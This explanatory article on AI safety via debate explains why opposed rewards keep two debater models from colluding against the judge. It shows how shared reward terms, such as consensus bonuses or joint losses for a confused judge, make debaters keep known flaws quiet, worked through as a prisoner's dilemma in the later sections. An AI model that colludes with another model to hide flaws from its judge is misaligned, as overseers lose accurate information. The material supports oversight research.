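# Zero-sum debate rewards as a safeguard against debater collusion

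## How AI debate works and how it is scored without an answer key

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person, a weaker AI model or a panel, and the verdict decides how much reward each system earns. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They expected AI systems to start giving answers with flaws too subtle for an unaided person to find, which would leave human supervisors unable to tell which answers to reward. A second system of equal ability might find those flaws if it had an incentive to look for them.

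The simplest version of their game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. Only one can win, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

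"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a judge who asks two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. A judge who stopped there would probably choose Bali because it is warmer. Alice then points out a problem the judge had not thought of, which is that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Alaska now looks like the right choice, until Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

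Neither debater lists everything that bears on the choice, such as Bali's beaches. If Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was enough to beat her first answer. Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. The full case for an opening move is an enormous tree of possible games, but an amateur learns something about the move by watching two strong players finish one game and counting the score. The comparison holds for arguments only if lying to the judge is harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as a question for experiment.

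### From verdict to reward

Debate trains models by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more frequent. In debate, the reward comes from the verdict. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model this way on competition-style mathematics. The model wrote a solution in the role of Alice and criticised it in the role of Bob, and a weaker Gemini model judged each exchange eight times. Alice's reward was v, the fraction of votes that went to her, and Bob's was 1 − v. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

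Alice and Bob were the same model given two different prompts, and it learned from both roles at once. This is self-play, which had already produced superhuman Go programs. Irving and colleagues liked it for debate because the opponent improves along with the learner, so the game does not become too easy. It also keeps the sides evenly matched, which matters because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

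After training, the model can give a user the answer it would have opened with at step 2, without running the other steps. This saves much computation, but the user never sees the objection an opponent would have made, so it matters a great deal whether the debaters made such objections during training.

### Opposed rewards, equilibrium and collusion

A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep right are in equilibrium, because either would cause a crash by swerving left alone. Researchers hope that self-play training settles near an equilibrium, so the case for debate depends largely on what debaters do there. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that guarantees training will settle this way.

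A game is zero-sum when the players' rewards always add up to zero. In a ten-euro bet, for example, one player wins the ten euros that the other loses. A game is constant-sum when the rewards always add up to some other fixed total, as when two people divide a cake. The DeepMind rewards are constant-sum because v and 1 − v always add up to 1. Subtracting one half from each reward makes the total zero without changing how much better one strategy is than another. The equilibria therefore stay the same, as Kenton and colleagues note. The term "opposed rewards" covers both kinds of game.

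Collusion is different because both players must be able to gain from it. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) presents as a standard definition the one from Foxabbott and colleagues, that agents collude against a victim when they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. In a debate the victim is the judge, so collusion means joint behaviour by which both debaters get higher rewards while the judge is worse informed. For example, each debater might know of a flaw in the other's answer but keep quiet because silence raises both their rewards.

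None of this requires a conversation between the colluders. In tacit collusion the players arrive at the profitable pattern without any message or agreement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of German petrol stations, which Assad and colleagues studied. After stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36%, although the algorithms had no channel through which to communicate. Each one had only the others' prices to go on. For debaters the equivalent of the market is the training reward. If both earn more when neither raises a certain kind of objection, training will make the objection rarer, and nobody has to have planned it. (Some researchers reserve the word "collusion" for agents that communicate, at least implicitly. The judge is no better off under the narrower definition.)

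### Questions without an answer key

An answer key makes it easy to check whether a debate worked. In the 2018 proposal's one machine-learning experiment, two debaters argued about a handwritten digit that the judge could not see, and revealed six of its pixels in total. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. The DeepMind team also had the correct answer to every mathematics problem. They kept the answers out of the debate rewards and used them to check whether the judge was still right.

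*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, 2019) explains why debates on harder questions are difficult to score. People want debate for problems that have no other source of truth, because if one existed they could train on it directly. But without one, they cannot measure whether the debate reached the right answer.

Moral questions are the obvious example of questions without an answer key. Irving and Askell expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good even with all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think. Policy questions mix such disagreements with forecasts, and a government that adopts one option never sees how the others would have turned out. For questions of strategy, outcomes eventually provide some evidence, but they come years later and depend heavily on luck. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language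 post about the proposal, already called for testing debate on value-laden questions on which human judges are biased.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. These questions had no answer key, so the researchers could not compute how often the judge was right and instead counted how often each debater won. Win rate measures persuasion, so a debater can score well while being wrong.

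Suppose a city council asks whether to ban private cars from the city centre. The leading proposal closes every street inside the ring road to private cars and relies on buses to carry the people who now drive. Part of the choice is about values, such as how much inconvenience cleaner air is worth, and that part has no answer key. But the proposal also has a serious factual flaw. Cars that can no longer enter the centre will use the ring road, which every bus has to cross. The proposal uses daily average traffic figures, and on average the junctions have spare capacity. During rush hour, however, more cars arrive than the junctions can clear. The queue grows for as long as the rush lasts and holds up the buses, so the bus service fails when most people need it.

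No single step of that is difficult, but the judges have to follow all of them and then distrust a reassuring average. A debater who raises the flaw could easily spend every statement on it and still leave the judges confused or divided, while they will immediately understand a debater who talks about cleaner air.

### Consensus, agreement and stability

A label-free measure scores a debate without using a known correct answer. For a question like the car ban, candidates include judge consensus, debater agreement and verdict stability.

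Judge consensus is how far several judges, or repeated samples of one judge, give the same verdict. Consensus is complete if all ten members of a panel side with Alice on the car ban, and absent if they split five to five. Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority of several judges might do better than one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three to seven judges on factual questions about science and technology. Human judges under weighted voting went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% after it. No way of combining AI judges produced a significant improvement, even as the panels grew. AI judges may also agree for reasons that have little to do with the debate. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026), by a Georgia Tech team, found that leading models often agree strongly as judges, partly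 because models from the same family share training data.

Debater agreement is the extent to which debaters end with the same answer. Most of the evidence on it comes from multi-agent debate, a related technique in which several models exchange answers and try to settle on one, usually with no judge and no training. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of commercial models assign blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum. Depending on the pair, the models agreed at once on 53% to 66% of the dilemmas and never agreed, within four rounds, on 9% to 17%. For the rest, a lot depended on which model gave way. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in at most 3.1% of the cases, while its partners changed theirs in 28% and 41%. Such agreement can arise because one model rarely changes its verdict, as well as from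 good arguments. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) therefore records a model's reported agreement separately from the movement in its actual position.

Agreement is also weaker evidence when models have discussed a question than when they have answered it independently. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral et al., 2026) compared three copies of a model that read each other's answers with three copies that only reconsidered their own. On questions with a reference answer, discussion raised accuracy over a simple vote by at most about one percentage point, and it made unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 points more frequent than private reconsideration did. The benchmark includes moral and public-policy questions, and 700 of its 2,400 questions have no reference answer, so a unanimous mistake on one of those would look the same as a unanimous good answer.

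Verdict stability is how little a verdict changes when the debate runs for more rounds, the speaking order changes or the judgment is repeated. The 2018 proposal suggested asking for the judge's opinion after different statements, and treated it as a sign of failure if each new statement still swung that opinion at the end. Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 debates that judges favoured whoever spoke second. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine AI models as judges. Repeating the question, adding irrelevant text or swapping the order of the arguments changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts on average, while sustained pushback from another AI model changed 62% to 91%. How stable a judge appears therefore depends heavily on how it is tested, and a stable verdict can still be wrong.

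### Why a measure tempts as a reward

A computer can calculate all three measures after every debate without an expert or an answer key, and higher numbers seem to indicate better debates. If the council's judges end up unanimous about the car ban, and remain so when someone reverses the speaking order, most people would take that as a good sign. Some systems already act on such numbers during a debate. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), an AI judge scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1 after each round, and a statistical rule uses the scores to decide when to stop. Developers could easily go further and reward the debaters for high scores.

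A similar method works in mathematics, where one can sample many answers from a model, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the model for giving it. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites earlier work in which this raised one model's majority-answer score on a standard mathematics test from 66.4% to 85.2%, with no answer key in training. Wilson, Huang and Huang argue that the method works because the majority's mistakes differ from problem to problem and cancel out over a large batch. They could flip up to 30% of correct labels at random without changing the direction of training, but flipping the same share by one common rule ruined it. They expect the method to fail where errors are shared, as with widespread misconceptions. Debate training may therefore fail in cases like the car ban, because a judge who trusts daily averages will trust them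 in every debate about traffic.

Developers have also made reward depend on agreement when training models on moral questions. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing personas and a dilemma, such as which of two patients should get the last ventilator. If the copies agreed within seven turns, an outside model scored their written solution from 0 to 5; otherwise the reward was zero. The trained model became much better at resolving conflicts, as intended. Rewarding agreement is reasonable for a negotiator, but a debater's job is to find what is wrong with the other side's answer. In 2018, Irving and colleagues considered a related change, rewarding both debaters when both act honestly, and rejected it because the two could collude.

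## Why opposed rewards leave debaters nothing to gain together

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training an AI system to win over a judge sounds a lot like training it to deceive. They thought that addressing this worry by rewarding both debaters whenever both argue honestly would make debate worse. Nobody has a definition of honesty that a training program could check, so the reward would go to debaters who look honest to the judge, and two debaters can look honest by telling lies that agree with each other. In a debate about the car ban, Alice could say that the ring road has spare capacity, and Bob could confirm it from the daily averages. The judge would see no contradiction, and both would collect the reward.

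Debate relies on Alice pointing out the flaws in Bob's arguments, which Irving and colleagues took to require an adversarial game. They gave the point only a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The two debaters' rewards always add up to the same total.
2. No joint plan, secret message or shared source of randomness can therefore raise both rewards.
3. Whenever a misleading claim helps one debater, the other gains by exposing it.
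4. The other debater is able to expose it, because refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

The reward formula keeps the total constant. Alice can receive the vote share v and Bob 1 − v, or the judge can give Alice any score a between −1 and 1 and give Bob −a. Irving and colleagues suggested the graded score because a debater who is losing a win-or-lose debate may gamble on a misleading argument, much as a Go player who is behind starts a risky fight. A software failure can still change the total. For example, a very capable Alice might hack the debate environment so that she and Bob both win from then on. Bob could win the current debate by reporting her, but he would have little reason to if he expected the hack to succeed.

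### No plan can raise both rewards

If the rewards always add up to c and Alice earns r on average, then Bob earns c − r on average. Any plan that raises Alice's average to r + d lowers Bob's to c − r − d.

The debaters' rewards would still add up to c in every debate, however they arrived at the plan, even if they agreed on it beforehand or hid messages to each other in their arguments.

In many games, shared randomness helps both players. A traffic light, for example, tells one driver to go and the other to wait, and both prefer this to guessing. Game theorists call such an arrangement a correlated equilibrium if neither player gains by ignoring the signal. Two copies of the same model could easily set one up, for instance by both reacting to a detail in the wording of the question. But *Correlated optimin* (2026) proves that in a finite two-player zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium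 gives the players exactly what they would get without the signal, and that no other joint plan is better for both.

### The minimax value

Opposed rewards also fix how much each debater can expect to earn. Suppose Alice defends the car ban. She can open with cleaner air or with road safety, and Bob has time to prepare a reply to only one of them. Her share of the votes depends on both choices:

| | Bob prepares for cleaner air | Bob prepares for road safety |
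|---|---|---|
| Alice opens with cleaner air | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Alice opens with road safety | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If Alice always opens with cleaner air, Bob will learn to prepare for it and she will get 0.4. If she always opens with road safety, she will get 0.3. But if she tosses a coin each time, she averages 0.55 whichever opening Bob prepares for. Bob can also hold her to 0.55 by preparing for cleaner air five times out of eight. So 0.55 is Alice's minimax value, the most she can guarantee herself against any opponent, and Bob's is the remaining 0.45. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) recounts von Neumann's 1928 proof that the most one player can guarantee always equals the least to which the other can hold her, provided both may randomise.

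Every equilibrium gives the debaters exactly these amounts. If Alice were getting less than 0.55, she could do better by tossing her coin. If she were getting more, Bob would be getting less than 0.45 and could do better with his five-in-eight mixture. Either way, one debater could gain by changing strategy alone, so the debaters were not in equilibrium. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lecture notes, gives the general version of this argument.

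Tacit collusion can arise when one equilibrium is better for every player than another and learning settles on it, as when all the petrol stations in a town charge high prices. Debaters with opposed rewards cannot collude this way because no equilibrium is better for both of them than another.

Theory only partly answers whether training reaches an equilibrium. A learner has "no regret" if, over a long series of games, it does about as well as it would have done by playing the best single strategy throughout. MacQueen (2023), in *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium*, gives a short proof of the well-known result that when two such learners play each other in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. However, the strategies they play at any given time may keep cycling.

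Debaters also choose among an enormous number of possible statements. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a learning method whose total regret after T rounds grows only like √(T ln N), where N is the number of possible statements. Regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, and even an astronomical N adds limited regret because it enters only through its logarithm. However, the method needs a helper that can find the best reply to a slightly randomised record of past play, and reinforcement learning on a language model is at best a rough substitute for that helper.

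### Repeated debates

Training consists of many debates, and a debater could base its behaviour in one on what happened in earlier ones. In most games, this makes cooperation possible. Two shops can keep prices high for years because each knows that the other would match a price cut. Debaters might trade favours in the same way, with Alice letting a false claim of Bob's pass in one debate so that he lets one of hers pass in a later one.

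Irving and colleagues claimed that repetition does not change optimal play in debate, because the games are zero-sum. The claim holds up fairly well. If the rewards in one debate sum to 1, the rewards in a hundred debates sum to 100, so the whole series is a constant-sum game and the two-line proof applies to it.

The standard theory of repeated games supports the same conclusion. Its central result, the folk theorem, is roughly that patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax value, by threatening to push anyone who cheats back down to that value. *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem* (2013) notes that no equilibrium can give a player less than this value. With opposed rewards, however, the two minimax values add up to the total reward, as 0.55 and 0.45 do in the example. No outcome can give both debaters more, so neither has anything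 to lose if cooperation breaks down.

Suppose Alice and Bob are evenly matched debaters who take turns losing on purpose. Each wins half the debates and averages a reward of 0.5, the same as if both had always tried to win. The arrangement is also hard to sustain, because once Alice has deliberately lost the first debate, Bob does better by trying to win the second, and Alice can predict this.

Remembering earlier debates can help a debater, but only at the opponent's expense. If Bob always prepares for cleaner air, a debater who remembers this will open with road safety every time and earn 0.7, well above the game's value. Irving and colleagues wrote that a strategy which treats each debate separately weakly dominates any equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that it never does worse. This holds for the reward a debater can guarantee, but it is too strong if it is meant to cover every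 opponent.

The result also depends on both debaters weighting early and late rewards the same way. If Alice gave more weight to early debates and Bob to late ones, both could gain by having Alice win the early debates and Bob win the late ones. Self-play makes this unlikely because both debaters are the same model, trained with the same settings.

### Who gains by exposing a false claim

The argument so far shows that debaters cannot gain together, but not that one of them gains by speaking up. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this in a simple model called feature debate. The world is a long list of facts, and the question asks for a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the car ban will speed up the buses. Each debater gives an answer, and the two then take turns revealing one fact each. The judge can check any fact, but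 only a fixed number in total. Alice's reward is the distance between Bob's answer and the judge's final belief, minus the distance between her own answer and that belief. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

Suppose Alice answers 0.8, Bob answers 0.3, and the judge currently believes 0.5. Alice's reward is Bob's distance from the judge's belief minus her own, or 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. If a misleading selection of facts moves the judge to 0.6, her reward rises to 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1, and Bob's falls by the same amount. Bob therefore has a reason to reveal whatever would move the judge back. Kovařík and Carey observe that whenever the judge's belief could shift, one debater wants the shift and the other opposes it, unless both are indifferent.

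The debaters' indifference is a practical problem because opposed rewards protect the judge only on matters that affect who wins. If rewards depend only on who wins, a misleading fact that raises the judge's confidence in the leading answer from 0.9 to 0.95 changes neither reward, so neither debater has a reason to object to it.

Economists have a similar result. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) models rivals, such as lobbyists, who order expert reports to sway a politician. When the rivals' payoffs are opposed, the politician typically learns the whole truth in every equilibrium. Either lobbyist can order a report that settles the question. If the politician would otherwise be left with a belief that suits one lobbyist better than the truth would, the other lobbyist loses by it and so has a reason to order a more revealing report.

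The result fails when the lobbyists can order only a very limited range of studies, and adding competition can then leave the politician with less information. The model also makes exposure easier than in debate, because the politician sees each study's design and findings, and nobody can falsify the findings.

### When both debaters give the same answer

The argument is weakest when both debaters give the same false answer. Irving and colleagues let debaters argue for the same answer so that neither has to defend a falsehood. But two debaters who tell the same lie and win half the votes each earn as much as two who both tell the truth. The cases differ in whether one debater would earn more by arguing against the shared answer, not in the total reward.

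In feature debate, whether a debater gains by abandoning a shared answer depends on what she can get the judge to believe. If both debaters say 0.5, each earns zero whatever the judge concludes, so neither has any reason to argue. The incentive must therefore apply earlier, when they choose their answers. Suppose the truth is 0.9 and either debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact. If Alice switches from 0.5 to 0.9 while Bob stays at 0.5, she can bring the judge to 0.9 and earn 0.4, while Bob loses 0.4. If they had shared the true answer instead, she would have lost 0.4 by switching to 0.5.

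Kovařík and Carey also construct a question on which a debater gains nothing by breaking ranks. It asks whether the number of "yes" facts on a list is odd, when each fact is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The judge considers odd and even equally likely until every fact is revealed, and neither debater has enough turns to reveal them all without the other's help. Either debater can therefore keep the judge's belief at 0.5 by withholding a single relevant fact. The true answer is either 0 or 1, but the only optimal answer is 0.5, and a debater who told the truth instead would lose 0.5.

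A model with a more realistic format leads to the same conclusion. In Sornwanee's (2026) *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, the debaters answer in turn, so Bob hears Alice's answer before giving his own. If they agree, the judge must accept their answer without a debate, and the winner is chosen at random. If they disagree, both present evidence and the judge chooses. Sornwanee first assumes that the truth is easier to argue for than the false answer, and that both debaters slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

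Suppose the truth is easier to argue for, and Alice gives the false answer. Bob wins half the time if he repeats it and wins outright if he gives the true answer. Winning matters more to him than his slight wish to mislead, so he tells the truth. Alice can foresee this, so she tells the truth to begin with. When the truth is harder to argue for, the same reasoning leads both debaters to give the false answer, even if both would slightly prefer the judge to be right.

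The number of debaters matters too. With three, Sornwanee finds that all of them give the false answer even when the truth is easier to argue for. Two debaters who agree beat one who does not, so nobody gains by being the only one to abandon a shared lie, and the slight preference for misleading the judge leads them to choose the lie over the truth. A constant total reward prevents all the debaters from gaining together, but two of them can still gain at the expense of a third.

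In the 2018 game, a debater who switches answers halfway should lose, so the chance to stop colluding comes when the debaters choose their answers. Suppose Alice and Bob have both learned to endorse the car ban. During training, Bob will occasionally try a different answer, such as that the ban should wait until the ring road can handle the traffic. If the judges can follow the argument about rush hour, this answer earns him more reward than agreeing with Alice, so training makes it more frequent. Otherwise, he learns to agree with her.

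Debaters that agree on the truth may stop practising how to point out lies. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget this skill, and then lose for a while to one that has started lying again.

### Provers that cooperate and provers that compete

Theoretical computer science has long studied the difference between partners and rivals. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a far more powerful prover that it does not trust. In some versions, two provers work together to convince the verifier, which can question them separately and compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects. The provers may agree on their answers beforehand, but they must not communicate once the questioning starts, because the verifier would then in effect be facing a single prover.

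In other versions the provers compete. The survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) calls them the yes-prover and the no-prover, since one argues that the answer is yes and the other that it is no. They don't need to be kept from talking to each other, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. Irving and colleagues went further and suggested that each debater might see the other's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes while it works. They expected this to make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute. The same access would ruin a proof that depends on cooperating provers being unable to communicate.

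Computer scientists compare these arrangements by the hardest problems each lets a verifier settle. If everything is public, competing provers can settle the problems in PSPACE, those a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues built their proposal on this result. If the verifier can exchange private messages with each competing prover, the range extends to EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, as *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) recounts. According to *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015), cooperating provers reach NEXP, where even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. Cooperating provers in separate rooms are thus at least as powerful as competing provers, and very probably more so, but the verifier has to make sure they cannot communicate.

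Some debate protocols restore some of this separation. Cross-examination, which Barnes and Christiano added to debate in 2020, lets a debater question a copy of its opponent that has not seen the later exchange. This extends debate to NEXP. Two copies of Alice have the same interests, so the judge learns something from comparing their answers only if the copies could not coordinate them. The copies therefore need to be isolated from each other, even though opposed rewards make isolation unnecessary between Alice and Bob.

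These classes describe what a verifier could settle if the debaters played perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) objects that this leaves out how debaters would learn to play well, and argues that research on supervising powerful AI should start from learning.

### Why a lie can survive opposed rewards

Opposed rewards remove the motive for collusion, but they do not by themselves lead the judge to the truth, because a debater who wants to expose a lie may be unable to. Debate therefore also relies on the assumption that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

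Kovařík and Carey show how debate can fail even when the judge reasons correctly and nobody states a false fact. Suppose a proposal works only if ten conditions all hold, each has a 50% chance of holding, and each debater has eight turns. All ten conditions hold, but the honest debater has time to prove only eight of them, while the dishonest one talks about other things. The judge is still unsure about the other two, so gives the proposal a 25% chance of working.

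A dishonest debater can also waste the other's turns. It might reveal that the bus company nearly went bankrupt. The honest debater then has to spend a turn explaining that the city has since refinanced it. Enough of these distractions will use up the judge's patience before the debate reaches the ring road.

A harder problem, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem, appeared in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many parts, only one of which is wrong, so that neither debater can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with prime numbers. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, and Bob runs a quick test which shows that it is not. Alice then divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that each range contains no factor.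 One of these claims must be false, but to find it Bob would have to factor the number, which may be practically impossible. Bob therefore loses the debate, even though his reward is opposed to Alice's and he knows that she is wrong.

Later work keeps the opposed rewards and changes the rules of the debate. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) treats human judgement as a black box that can answer questions but doesn't reveal how it works. The main theorems about a single prover fail in this setting. The paper recovers efficient checking by making two provers compete in a zero-sum game, since a rival can point to the one step that a person should check. In its protocols, the honest debater needs only moderate computing power to win, even against an opponent with unlimited power. A person could supervise the drafting of a long contract by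 reading a fixed number of its sentences. The protocols require the debaters to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could in principle check from start to finish.

Prover-estimator debate, first released in 2025, avoids this requirement. Alice receives a payoff V and Bob receives −V. Alice breaks her claim into parts, and Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true. Alice then earns points by picking a wrong estimate and saying whether it is too high or too low.

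Suppose one of Alice's ten parts is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives every part a 10% chance of being false. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 0.1, and she now gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself.

In return, an honest Alice has to avoid fragile arguments, in which small doubts about the parts add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee holds only where a sturdier argument exists. An earlier preprint defined sturdiness incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem, but the 2026 revision corrects it. The guarantee also assumes that Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then finds a good reply to it.

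Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) remove this last condition for the same class of problems in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. In their protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. At each step, Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of its parts to examine further.

Suppose Alice claims that most studies in a field support a conclusion, and she counts two thirds of them as supporting it. If most do not, at least a quarter of the studies she counted don't belong, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of them at random. If she instead counts 50 out of 99 studies, a single miscounted study could overturn the majority, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive to error.

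These protocols define a correct answer as one that follows from the human judge's answers to the smallest questions. For the car ban, this is reasonable for the part of the question about values. But if a debater asks whether a junction with spare capacity on average can still jam at rush hour, and people confidently give the wrong answer, the debate's verdict will be based on their mistake.

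## How a shared reward makes silence pay

Suppose the developers of a debate system add a bonus that both debaters receive when the judges agree with one another. The two rewards then no longer add up to a fixed total. Although the bonus favours neither side, it gives each debater a reason to care about its size as well as about winning.

### The opposed half and the common half

Any pair of rewards splits into a part over which the debaters compete and a part that they share. If Alice earns rA and Bob earns rB, the two parts are:

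- the opposed half, which is (rA − rB)/2 for Alice and the negative of that for Bob
- the common half, which is (rA + rB)/2 for both of them

If Alice earns 0.9 and Bob earns 0.5, the common part of their rewards is the average, 0.7. The opposed part adds 0.2 for Alice and subtracts 0.2 for Bob. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) uses this split to divide any two-player game into a zero-sum game and a "team" game in which both players always receive the same payoff.

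When the debaters divide the judges' votes, the common half is 0.5 in every debate. They can't change it, so only the opposed half affects how they argue. Adding a shared term to the reward makes the common half depend on what the debaters do.

A larger common half does not always lead to cooperation. In a shorter paper, *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, Kalai and Kalai describe two hot-dog vendors who choose each day between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second earns $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Both go to the beach, where they earn $300 and $100. If the second vendor moved to the airport, they would earn $600 and $80. The common half would rise from $200 to $340, but the second vendor would earn $20 less, so she stays at the beach unless the first vendor pays her to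 leave.

Debaters can't pay each other, so a shared reward term changes a debater's behavior only if the debater gains more from it than it loses on the part of the reward the debaters compete for.

### When it pays to point out a flaw

Let each debater's reward be the chance of winning plus λ times the shared term, where λ is a weight the developers choose. In the debate about the car ban, Bob knows the buses will get stuck at the ring road. If he says so, his chance of winning rises by Δ because some judges follow the argument, but the shared term falls by δ because other judges don't, which divides the panel.

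Speaking therefore changes Bob's reward by Δ − λδ. He gains by pointing out the flaw only if Δ is greater than λδ.

Suppose the argument adds 5 percentage points to Bob's chance of winning and lowers judge consensus from 1 to 0.9. Then Δ is 0.05 and δ is 0.10, and silence pays once λ exceeds 0.5:

| Weight λ | Change in Bob's reward if he speaks | Change in Alice's reward if he speaks |
|---|---|---|
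| 0 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | +0.025 | −0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 1 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

In the last row, both debaters get a higher reward if Bob says nothing, and the council never hears that its buses will be late. Bob's silence is collusion, even though he has considered only his own reward.

A small weight does not remove the problem, because Bob's choice also depends on how easy the flaw is to explain. If the judges can grasp a flaw at once, pointing it out wins many votes and confuses almost nobody, so Bob will do it at nearly any weight. But if a flaw adds only one percentage point to his chance of winning and lowers consensus by 0.2, Bob will keep quiet even when λ is just 0.1, since he would gain 0.01 and lose 0.02. The shared term therefore first suppresses the flaws that are hardest to explain, which are also the ones for which judges most need a debate.

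The rule can also help the judge. If pointing out a flaw raises the shared term, Bob has an extra reason to speak, and he might admit a flaw in his own answer. Whether a shared term helps therefore depends on whether it rises when the judge is better informed. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a collaborative debate in which, in theory, both debaters earn more for messages that reduce uncertainty about the correct answer. That reward depends on the correct answer, so a label-free measure cannot supply it.

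### Keeping quiet about each other's flaws

Now suppose Alice also knows of a flaw in Bob's answer, and raising it would have the same effects. Let λ be 0.25, and let consensus be 1 if neither debater speaks up. Each cell gives Alice's reward first and Bob's second:

| | Bob keeps quiet | Bob raises a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps quiet | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.675, 0.775 |
| Alice raises a flaw | 0.775, 0.675 | 0.70, 0.70 |

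Each debater does better by speaking, whatever the other does. But if both speak, each gets 0.70, which is less than the 0.75 each would get if both kept quiet. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without the shared term, each debater would get 0.5 in either case, so they would gain nothing by agreeing to keep quiet.

In a short paragraph on the limits of their model, Kovařík and Carey note that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may start to cooperate on the principle "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". They expect this if both debaters earn a reward when both answers seem good, or if both receive a penalty when the debate is inconclusive.

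The weight λ determines how much the debaters need to coordinate. When λ is above 0.5 in this example, each debater is better off silent even if the other speaks, so they don't need an agreement. When λ is between 0 and 0.5, both are better off if they both stay silent than if they both speak, but each would gain by speaking while the other stays silent. A developer who keeps the weight in this lower range is relying on the debaters not to learn to cooperate.

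### Penalising both debaters for a confused judge

A rule can create a shared term without mentioning consensus or agreement. In 2020 Kovařík gave the example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater speaks if confusion counts as a draw, but keeps quiet if it means that both debaters lose.

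Kovařík did not say how likely the debater was to win in the first place, so these numbers are only one reading of the example. Suppose Bob wins half the time if he keeps quiet about the flaw. If he raises it, the judge is confused 10% of the time, and Bob wins 55% of the remaining debates.

- If a confused judge declares a draw worth one half to each debater, speaking earns Bob 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. Silence earns him 0.5, so he speaks.
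- If both debaters lose when the judge is confused, speaking earns Bob 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. He therefore keeps quiet.

Bob breaks even if a confused judge gives each debater 0.05. Anything less makes silence the better choice.

Speaking lowers the common half of Bob's reward by more than it raises the other half. When he speaks, both debaters lose in a tenth of the debates, and in those debates the total drops from 1 to 0 and the common half from 0.5 to 0. This lowers his reward by 0.05 on average, while his advantage over Alice in the other debates adds only 0.045.

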